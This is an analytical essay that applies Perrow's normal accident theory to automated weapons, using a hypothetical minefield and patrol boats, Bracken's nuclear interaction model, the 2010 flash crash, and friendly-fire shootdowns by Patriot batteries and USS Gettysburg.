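Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a relationship between accidental releases and the availability of resources, which he treats as a factor in coupling. If there were no real relationship, one this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred samples. Wolf suggests that managers' budget decisions, as well as the manufacturing process, may cause tight coupling. By the same reasoning, two military units with identical weapons could differ in coupling if one has fewer people to watch them.

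The refinery results support Perrow, but a single corroded pipe can cause a release, so a count of releases includes more than system accidents. Wolf's index also works only for refineries.

Sammarco, who worked at an American mining safety laboratory, wanted a measure for computerised equipment after unpredictable machine movements had injured and killed miners in the United States and Australia. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with arrows showing which variables depend on which others, and calculated 15 measures from it. One is the number of independent paths, which for a connected graph equals the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. A chain of four points has three arrows, so it has 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 path. Sammarco's tangled example also has four points but has seven arrows, which gives five paths.

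He then asked 32 people to operate two versions of a simulated lighting control system, one more complex than the other. Half began with each version, so that practice would not favour either one. Participants found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their answers. The experiment covered only three of Perrow's marks of complexity and none of coupling, and a lighting system is much simpler than a weapon network.

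In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents the theory covers. Sammarco quotes his complaint that the theory has no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Wolf and Sammarco partly answer this objection by showing that researchers can devise criteria within one industry. But nobody can compare the number of states in a refinery with the number of paths in a lighting system, so their measures could not place both systems on the same chart.

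Testing the theory itself is even harder. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the absence of normal accidents so far never rules out a future one. A high score also doesn't establish what caused a particular accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a Patriot air defence failure in the 1991 Gulf War. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the failure was not a normal accident because specialists understood the fault and had already written a fix.

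*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls it a common misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are freak accidents caused by inherently unforeseeable interactions. Perrow would agree about Chernobyl, but Three Mile Island is his central example of an accident caused by such interactions.

### A minefield scored on fourteen marks

We can more easily check whether two careful people would give a weapon the same score. Suppose an army buries 200 anti-vehicle mines along a border, each with its own pressure fuse. It fences the field, puts up warning signs and keeps a map. Any vehicle that is heavy enough will set off a mine it drives over, without a person choosing the target. A milk lorry then strays through a gap in the fence.

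The minefield scores low on six of Perrow's eight marks of complexity. The mines lie too far apart to set each other off. They have no interconnected subsystems, feedback loops or interacting controls, because each fuse works alone and does one job. The army could easily substitute another kind of mine or a ditch, and engineers understand pressure fuses well.

Information, however, is indirect, since nobody can see whether a buried mine has decayed or a flood has moved it. Common-mode connections are debatable because the mines share a fuse design but no wiring. Overall, the minefield is fairly linear.

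The six marks of tight coupling are harder to score. One scorer might consider what happens when a lorry drives over a mine, while another might consider how a fault in one mine affects the rest of the field.

| Mark of tight coupling | One mine and the lorry | One mine and the rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| No delays possible | Tight: the mine explodes at once | Loose: other drivers can stop and wait |
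| Invariant sequence | Tight: weight, fuse, explosion | Loose: mines can go off in any order |
| Only one method | Tight: the mine can only explode | Loose: soldiers or a ditch could also block the way |
| Little slack in supplies and people | Tight: nobody is there to intervene | Loose: the field still works with ten duds |
| Deliberate buffers | Tight: the driver depends on the planned fence and signs | Tight: the army had to plan the spacing |
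| Limited, designed-in substitutions | Tight: nobody can take over from the fuse | Loose: neighbouring mines cover for a dud |

The first scorer gives the minefield six tight marks and would put it near dams, among linear but tightly coupled systems. The second gives it five loose marks and one tight one, and would put it near assembly lines. On Williams and Yampolskiy's table, the risk of a system accident would be medium for the first placement and low for the second.

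### Speed and spread

Scorers disagree about a mine's coupling because the term covers both how fast a weapon acts and how far a failure spreads. Slack is the time available to intervene minus the time needed. A mine explodes too fast for anyone to save the milk lorry that sets it off, so the slack for that lorry is negative. But if a second lorry is a minute behind and its driver needs ten seconds to stop, the slack for keeping the accident from spreading to it is 50 seconds.

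Speed and spread can also vary separately in everyday life. A mousetrap snaps shut before anyone can pull a finger away, but it doesn't set off the trap in the next room. Damp can spread through a row of houses, but it takes years.

This ambiguity helps explain why earlier writers disagreed about how tightly coupled AI is. Maas treats "tightly-coupled and fast" as a single property, so he finds tight coupling wherever AI acts quickly. Bianchi and colleagues look mainly at whether models feed into one another, so they find looser coupling. Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling by connections but rate HAL's navigation as loosely coupled because it takes a long time.

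A fault can also affect many weapons without spreading between them. Suppose each of the 200 fuses has an independent 1 per cent chance of a defect that makes it react to a light car. On average, two mines will be defective. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the design they share has this defect, the average is still two, but either none of the mines is defective or all 200 are. Scharre's warning about weapons of the same type concerns this second case, which a scorer would miss by looking only for failures that spread from one weapon to another.

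It is therefore more useful to place a weapon within a range, and to report the marks that determine it along with separate judgements of how quickly a failure happens and how far it spreads. The minefield is fairly linear, but its coupling ranges from loose to tight because each mine explodes instantly but works independently of the others. If the army linked the mines by radio so that one detection could set off several, a single false detection would spread, and a scorer who had rated the coupling as loose because the mines were independent would have to move the minefield up the chart.

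## Where does the system begin and end?

The minefield's coupling depended on whether a scorer looked at one mine or the whole field. Scorers face the same choice with any weapon, because they must first draw a system boundary, the line between the system and its environment. An armed patrol boat, the navy that operates it, and a standoff between that navy and a rival may each fall in a different place on Perrow's chart.

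### Perrow's four levels

Perrow divides a system into parts, units, subsystems and the system as a whole. In *Book Review*'s nuclear example, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, the secondary cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the entire plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems, is the system. Damage that stays within a part or unit is an incident, even if the plant has to shut down. Damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole plant is an accident. Designers often put safety devices, such as spare pumps, where units meet subsystems, so whether those devices work often determines whether an incident becomes an accident.

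Whether a failure counts as an accident or an incident depends on what the analyst treats as the whole system. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat sinks after an electrical fault. If the analyst is studying the boat, this is an accident, because the entire system has been lost. In a study of a fleet of 200 vessels, the boat is one unit, so its loss is an incident.

People are just as hard to assign to a level. Perrow counts a miner as a part, a reactor operator as a subsystem and the population downwind of Chernobyl as outside the system. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary, adds that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. An unexpected interaction between two working parts could then be classed as the failure of a third, the interface.

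Perrow's levels measure damage to the system, so they can miss harm that a weapon does to people outside it. If a patrol boat shoots at fishermen by mistake, its gun, engine and radar may all still work. The shooting counts as an accident only if the analyst includes the fishermen in the system or treats attacking the right targets as one of the system's functions.

### Accidents that reveal a wider system

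Sometimes people discover that a system extends further than they thought only when something goes wrong. Perrow calls such cases "eco-system accidents." In one example from *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, the US Army forced contaminated water down a two-mile-deep well near Denver. Six weeks later, the area had its first earthquake in 81 years, and almost daily tremors followed. The water was opening old cracks in the rock, which made the local geology part of the army's waste disposal system.

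Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* recounts a stranger case at Lake Peigneur in Louisiana. Texaco was drilling for oil in the shallow lake while another company mined salt underneath it. The drill broke into the mine, and the lake drained through the hole in seven hours, taking several barges, a tug and 65 acres of gardens. A shipping canal to the Gulf of Mexico began to flow backwards. Nobody died, and each company blamed the other. An analyst who had scored the oil rig and the mine separately would have missed the interaction that destroyed both.

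### One patrol boat at four boundaries

Suppose a navy guards a strait with uncrewed boats, each carrying a radar, a camera and a gun. When a boat's software classifies a vessel as hostile, the boat waits 20 seconds and then fires, unless an operator on shore cancels the attack. The operator needs 12 seconds to check the picture and cancel, which leaves 8 seconds of slack.

| Boundary | Changes in complexity | Changes in coupling |
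|---|---|---|
| One boat | Equipment is close together, and the operator has only indirect information | Little time, and nobody aboard to improvise a repair |
| A group of six boats | Common-mode connections and feedback loops appear | Tighter because one operator has less time per boat, looser because boats can replace one another |
| The fleet's sensor and command network | More interacting controls, and information is less direct | Looser where staff have other sensors and can stop every boat, tighter where errors spread automatically |
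| Two rival fleets | New feedback loops, and much less understanding of the whole | Tighter because neither side can make the other wait, and buffers need planning in advance |

The group is more complex than the single boat because its members share what they detect. Suppose one boat reports a contact as probably hostile. A second boat counts the report as independent evidence and raises its own rating, and the first then counts that higher rating as confirmation. If all six boats prepare to fire at different vessels at once, a single operator needs 72 seconds to check them, which leaves a slack of minus 52 seconds for the last one.

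The next boundary also includes aircraft, satellites, a command centre and the software that merges their data. Officers now see symbols on a shared map rather than raw radar returns, and a false symbol can reach every boat. But they can also compare the map with what an aircraft crew sees. If one order halts all six boats within 15 seconds, the slack is positive again, at 5 seconds. The wider system is more complex than the narrower one, but it gives people more time to prevent a mistaken attack.

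The rival fleet changes the system's boundary again. Its boats turn, follow or fire according to their own rules, which their designers keep secret. No engineer has tested the two fleets together. The order that halts the six boats doesn't stop the rival's boats, which may keep reacting to what the six did before they stopped.

### Bracken's two-sided nuclear system

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay from the last years of the Cold War, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued for drawing the system's boundary around both superpowers. He started with the forces of one country. An ordinary army is loosely coupled, so it can lose one part and fight on with the rest. A nuclear force can't depend on that, because a single enemy submarine might destroy much of its bomber fleet or kill the country's leaders. Commanders therefore relied on immediate warning, central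 direction and prearranged reactions, which tied the warning system tightly to the weapons.

Each superpower also pointed its sensors at the other's forces. When one side took a precaution, such as moving bombers, the other detected it and might respond with its own, which the first side would then detect. Bracken concluded that American and Soviet forces had in certain respects "combined into a single gigantic nuclear system", in which a small disturbance could grow as it passed back and forth.

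Whether a disturbance grows depends on the product of the two sides' reaction rates. Suppose the Americans answer each Soviet move with one 1.5 times as large, and the Soviets answer each American move with one 0.5 times as large. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.75 after one full round and 0.56 after two, and eventually dies away. If the Soviets instead answer with moves 0.8 times as large, the disturbance grows to 1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing. The Americans react the same way in both cases, so someone who studied only their forces couldn't predict which would happen.

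In Bracken's clearest example of two-way interaction, the two sides' reactions restored calm. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the east coast of the United States. The Americans raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this almost immediately, and the submarines soon returned to their usual patrol areas. Bracken expected much stronger reactions if both sides were already on high alert.

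His example from the Suez crisis shows how a false picture can form. On the night of 5 November 1956, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the hundred fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. Because the reports arrived together, they looked like parts of one operation. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. This is good evidence of interactive complexity in Western warning systems, but not of a two-sided loop, since the Soviets were not responding to any Western precaution.

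Bracken's third case, the outbreak of war in 1914, does have such a loop. One country's mobilisation prompted the next, and alerts were easy to raise but very hard to reverse. Yet he stresses that everything functioned as it was supposed to. The case therefore fits poorly with Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires several failures. Two fleets might also escalate while every boat follows its rules correctly. An analyst who wants to treat that escalation as an accident needs Leveson's broader view, which includes accidents where every part works as specified.

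Bracken thought a faulty chip was unlikely to start a war. He believed added layers of checking had made war from a single failure much less likely than it had been 25 years earlier, but he worried about several errors happening together in a crisis. Like Perrow, though, he describes a wider alert in November 1979 than Brown's memorandum to Carter supports.

Bracken's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019) extends the argument to at least eighteen countries, including nine with nuclear weapons, five that host American ones, and others that supply warning or intelligence. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Going from two nuclear powers to nine raises the number of pairs from one to 36, though many of those pairs are not rivals. Bracken admits that nobody yet knows how this larger system behaves, so his case for tight coupling at this scale is a hypothesis. He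 also complains that analysts still tend to study each national system in isolation.

The boundary is also moving because governments are joining systems together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to connect command networks across the armed services. The programme is meant to include nuclear command, and a version of it extends to allies.

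### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets offer a better-documented case of separately designed programs forming one system. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Staff from the country's two market regulators traced the start to a large investor selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track an index of 500 big American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

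Much of the high volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. High volume usually means that plenty of people are willing to buy, but this trading added no lasting buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the investor's algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 did, it would aim to sell 4,500. So when the other programs sold off their contracts, they made the algorithm sell faster.

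The trouble spread from futures to shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45:28, buy orders for a large fund that follows the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The official report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), says such a pause gives people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset.

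The crash supports the idea that two fleets' software could interact in ways that neither navy designed, but it is a poor guide to how such an interaction would end. The exchange could stop everyone at once because all E-Mini trades went through it. Opposing militaries have no shared authority that can pause both sides, and a fleet that pauses alone for five seconds gives its rival a chance to shoot first. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the day's most extreme trades afterwards.

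Rivals could agree on a pause in advance, but each would want proof that the other's boats would observe it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Inspectors once measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. A minimum distance between the two fleets would be easier to check than code, and it would give both sides more time.

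### Can a wide boundary make anything look dangerous?

Hopkins complains that Perrow's theory is vague, and a movable boundary makes it vaguer. An analyst who wants an alarming result can keep adding things to the system until one appears. A kettle is a simple device, but millions of kettles switched on at half-time in a football match are a serious problem for the people who balance a power grid.

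The objection is stronger for complexity than for coupling. Adding parts can't reduce the number of complex interactions, but it can reduce their share. If a boat has 100 interactions, 10 of them complex, and the network adds 900 more, 5 of them complex, the number rises from 10 to 15 while the share falls from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Perrow's chart doesn't make clear whether the number or the share matters. Coupling can loosen in absolute terms, as it did when the command centre gained the power to halt all six boats.

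Some boundaries are also built into the equipment and procedures. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) suggests splitting risky systems into units joined by monitored links, although this makes them less efficient. Air traffic control already works this way. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how it divides the sky into sectors and strictly limits how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. An analyst has good reason to score patrol boats separately if a person checks each report that passes between them, but scoring the group as one system makes more sense if software merges the reports automatically.

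Another way to limit the analyst's freedom is to name the harm first and include only what could cause or prevent it in time:

- **Friendly fire.** The system includes everything that tells a boat where its own side's vessels are, so the fleet's network belongs inside. Everyone in it wants to stop a mistaken attack, and a single order may be enough, which loosens the coupling.
- **Civilian deaths.** The system includes the boat, any boats that share data with it, and the fishermen. Whether the fishermen know about the danger zone and can turn away in time affects the slack as much as the operator's speed does.
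- **Escalation.** The system includes both fleets and the leaders who direct them. Complexity is high because neither side knows the other's rules, while coupling depends heavily on how far apart the fleets stay.

This approach explains why the same boat can defensibly be placed at several points on the chart, and it keeps an analyst from including the rival's satellites in the system when the question is whether an operator can save a fishing boat. It works less well for eco-system accidents. The drillers at Lake Peigneur could have listed the loss of their rig as a harm and still left the salt mine off the list of causes. Dulac and colleagues offer the partial answer that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking. Similarly, a rule that keeps rival fleets apart can slow escalation whatever sets it off.

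The harms are not always separate. If the fishermen are citizens of the rival state, their deaths could be the disturbance that passes back and forth between the fleets, and an analyst would need the widest boundary to judge a shooting by one boat.

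## Where do automatic air and missile defences fall?

Unlike the imaginary patrol boats in the strait, automatic air defences have a combat record of several decades. Their best-documented unintended engagements are attacks on friendly aircraft. For these attacks, the system includes the battery or ship that fires, the headquarters and sensors that share data with it, and the equipment aboard each aircraft that identifies it as friendly.

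### From detection to firing

An engagement has six steps:

1. Detect: a radar picks up an echo.
2. Track: software joins successive echoes into a path with a speed, height and direction.
3. Classify: software compares the path with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles.
4. Check friend or foe: the defender sends a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft replies. The equipment is known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe".
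5. Assign: an officer or the software picks a launcher or gun.
6. Fire: the weapon shoots, and in some systems the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

A correct reply to the friend-or-foe check is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply doesn't confirm an enemy, because the aircraft could be a friend with a dead transponder or one whose codes the defender doesn't have.

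Under manual control, people carry out most or all of these steps. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, also has two modes that are more automated. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes them, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies targets, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which makes Patriot a semi-autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. If an operator is too confused, distracted or slow to act in time, Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

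Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, offers finer settings. The crew can specify in advance, by speed, height or direction, which tracks the ship may fire on without further approval, and decide on the rest themselves. Phalanx, a gun that serves as a ship's last defence, has its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it carries out the whole sequence from detection to firing by itself, while in manual mode an operator must press a button to fire.

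A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and commanders facing a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, drones and returning bombers, where much the same logic produces far more unexpected interactions. Patriot's position on Perrow's chart therefore depends on what else is flying nearby as well as on its software.

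### The time budget

A missile flying at 1 km per second that a ship first detects 20 km away will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship must destroy it at least 4 km away, the interceptor has to reach it within 16 seconds of detection. An interceptor that also flies at 1 km per second needs 4 seconds to travel that far, so it must launch by second 12. Tracking, classifying, checking IFF and readying the launcher might take 6 seconds, which leaves 6 for the decision. An operator who needs 4 seconds to check the picture has 2 seconds of slack.

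Small changes in the situation have a large effect on that figure.

| Incoming missile | Time to impact | Left for the decision | Slack if a check takes 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km per second, first seen at 15 km | 15 s | 1 s | −3 s |
| 1 km per second, first seen at 20 km | 20 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| 1 km per second, first seen at 40 km | 40 s | 26 s | 22 s |
| 0.3 km per second, first seen at 20 km | 67 s | about 43 s | about 39 s |

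Doubling the distance at which the ship detects the missile, for example with a radar aircraft overhead, multiplies the slack by eleven. If the missile is detected at 15 km, no operator can approve each shot in time. Phalanx leaves even less time, because its effective range is only about 1.5 km, which a missile at this speed covers in a second and a half.

At 20 km, there is also no time to fire again after a miss. Even if the system fires automatically at second 6, the interceptor meets the incoming missile at second 13, one second after the last useful moment to fire again. A crew that wants a second shot has to fire both interceptors before it knows whether the first one worked.

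The timing is different when the software has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. A jet approaching at 0.3 km per second is still about 18 km away when an automatic system fires at second 6, and the interceptor takes 14 seconds to reach it. A crew that recognised the error and aborted in 4 seconds would have 10 seconds of slack. In practice, crews have needed much longer than that to realise whom they were shooting at.

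### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. (Some accounts give the date as 23 March.)

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed a missile was coming straight at their radar. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional study, explains that the stored criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

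The battery queried the aircraft and got no usable reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which the aircrew had thought was working normally. Patriot's software also counted the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. A single transponder failure could therefore count against the aircraft both when the software classified it and when the Patriot crew checked it.

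Vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal, and its operators were newly trained. The UK Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its battalion headquarters, whether or not a person decided to fire. According to the inquiry summary, reproduced in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the missing voice and data links may also have made it harder for the battery to receive the codes for Mode 1, one type of IFF.

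| Link in the chain | Axis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide missile criteria matched a landing jet | Complexity | Nobody had worked out how the settings would treat local traffic |
| The transponder failed without its crew noticing | Complexity | Information about the fault was indirect |
| IFF silence affected both the classification and the check | Complexity | One failure had two effects, a common-mode connection |
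| The battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Coupling | A spare way to recognise a friend was missing |
| The battery had no link to headquarters | Coupling | Nobody else could correct the picture |
| The crew had learned to fire early and trust the system | Coupling | Training used up the time available |

The last link matters most for the coupling score. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire. The engagement therefore had slack, but crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

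That passage also suggests that a person decided to shoot, or at least had a real chance not to. Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, so it is unclear from these accounts how the missile came to be fired. Ivor Caplin, the minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004).

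### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired. Patriot units kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire at it until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. This error is an example of complexity in Perrow's sense, because crews had only the radar's output to judge by.

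At battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the air battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The ready setting and the automatic mode were each simple enough, but in combination they turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot, which is what Perrow means by interacting controls. Tight coupling made the mistake hard to undo, because no step remained between "ready" and launch.

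The interceptor then flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot's newer interceptors switch on their own seeker near the end of the flight and destroy a target by hitting it. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

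This case fits Perrow's definition of a system accident better than the Tornado case does. A false track, a misunderstood order, a forgotten setting and a passing jet combined in a way that nobody had planned for. The accident also resulted from the attempt to loosen the coupling, because standby gave commanders time by giving the launcher switch a second function.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

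### What the Army knew and what it changed

Early guidance told Patriot units not to use automatic mode, but the mode appeared to work against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army then cut crew training and used less experienced crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the human side of automated air defence, and a member of the later investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

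This makes it a little awkward for him to call the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because a system accident is supposed to involve an interaction that nobody anticipated. He partly answers this objection by saying that specialists can predict the kinds of error that automation will produce, but not their number or timing. Someone who had read his paper in 1992 could have expected a crew to trust a wrong classification, but would have found it much harder to foresee that a standby rule, an ambiguous order and radar interference would combine in a single engagement.

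Hawley's explanation centres on the demands of supervision. After the shootdowns, a general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. Operators who rarely intervene lose track of the situation and take longer to understand it when something goes wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if it is officially under human control.

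The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the operators. SpaceNews reported that the board found Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor combat identification and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes its members as "puzzled" that the long-standing identification problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

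The board examined a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter. Fox News reported that the fighter bombed the radar. One friendly unit's wrong classification prompted another to attack it. An analyst who scored only the battery would miss this feedback loop.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. The Army later added oversight to the chain of approval and put cases like those of 2003 into its training. Crews now learn to question a classification by calling up the data behind it. Hawley thinks the most important change was admitting that the system can be wrong. But as of 2017 the courses were not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and the same kinds of error turned up in tests whenever events didn't follow the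 script.

### USS Gettysburg

More human control does not necessarily make the picture clearer. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, and nearly hit a second. *Gettysburg* carries the Aegis system, as did USS *Vincennes* when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Navy investigators attributed the shots to a decision by *Gettysburg*'s captain, so the engagement was semi-autonomous by the definitions used here.

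Iran-backed Houthi forces had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of those missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how many sources of information had failed together. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the data network that shows ships and aircraft where friendly forces are, kept dropping out. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

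Each of these problems alone would have been a nuisance, but together they removed most of the ways the crew could have told a returning jet from a missile. Believing that every friendly aircraft had landed, the crew had the two jets tagged as "unknown", according to Air Force Times (2025).

*Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. It had no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises this lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues who would challenge a mistaken order) on the cruiser.

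The coupling was tight because there was little time to stop a second missile after the first was fired. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The second missile left within about a minute of the first, but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire, about four minutes too late to prevent the second launch. The second jet survived because the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire.

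The investigators called the shootdown entirely avoidable and said the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Perrow would probably question how available that information was. As at Three Mile Island, the facts existed, here scattered somewhere in the strike group, but the people who needed them couldn't put them together in time. However, much of the trouble had been visible for weeks. Sailors had seen IFF and Link 16 fail repeatedly, and reports of the failures did not properly reach their superiors. That looks more like the organisational neglect Sagan described than an unforeseeable interaction.

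The Navy found that the software problem affecting IFF existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. It could therefore mislead many ships at once, like a flaw in the minefield's shared fuse design. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Several later cases look at first like more failures of automatic air defence, but most turn out to be something else or remain unexplained.

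In October 2025 Ukraine's navy said Russian air defences had shot down a Russian Su-30SM fighter over Crimea during a drone attack. The navy cited intercepted radio messages. Russia had not commented when The Moscow Times (2025) reported the claim. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Navy Spokesperson* (2025) lists other causes that the Russian side was reportedly considering, including a technical fault and a collision with a drone.

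In February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a small drone over Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which had not told the Pentagon it was flying there, according to DroneXL (2026). The weapon apparently did what its operators wanted. The failure was in communication between the two agencies, so an analyst who examined only the laser would miss it.

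Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon cited people familiar with the case who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was more likely responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and nobody has explained publicly why IFF didn't prevent the attack.

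Most recently, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026).

| Loss | What fired | How automated |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot battery | Crew could have held fire; accounts of the mode differ |
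| F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot battery | Automatic launch after an order to get ready |
| F/A-18F, December 2024 | USS *Gettysburg* | Captain decided to fire |
| Su-30SM, October 2025 | Russian air defences, according to Ukraine | Unknown |
| Border agency drone, February 2026 | US military laser | Not reported |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Probably a Kuwaiti fighter | Presumably a pilot's decision |
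| F-16, December 2026 | Another US aircraft | Under investigation |

Only the 2003 F/A-18 case clearly involved an automatic launch. The list can't show whether automatic modes are safer, because nobody has published how many hours each mode was in use or how many friendly aircraft flew past. It does show that, even with much less automation, crews and pilots make the same error of firing on a friend they couldn't identify.

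### One gun or many batteries

A single Phalanx defending one ship far from any other is a fairly simple case. It uses its own radars and has one job. Its speed leaves no slack for the object it is firing at, but a fault in it can't spread to other ships or guns. It belongs in the upper half of the chart, a little to the linear side of the middle, near the minefield as scored for a single mine and a lorry.

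A ship's surroundings can change where its automatic gun falls on Perrow's chart. Ships release chaff, clouds of metallic strips, to confuse incoming missiles. If a neighbouring ship releases chaff, the gun might aim at it and hit the ship behind it. Both crews would have followed their own procedures, and their defences would have interacted only because the ships were close together.

Batteries that share tracks are further towards the complex side of the chart, because each depends on radars, codes and settings that its own crew can't inspect. The effect of sharing on coupling is less clear. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no link to a headquarters that might have corrected the crew, but the order that led to the F/A-18 being shot down came through such a link.

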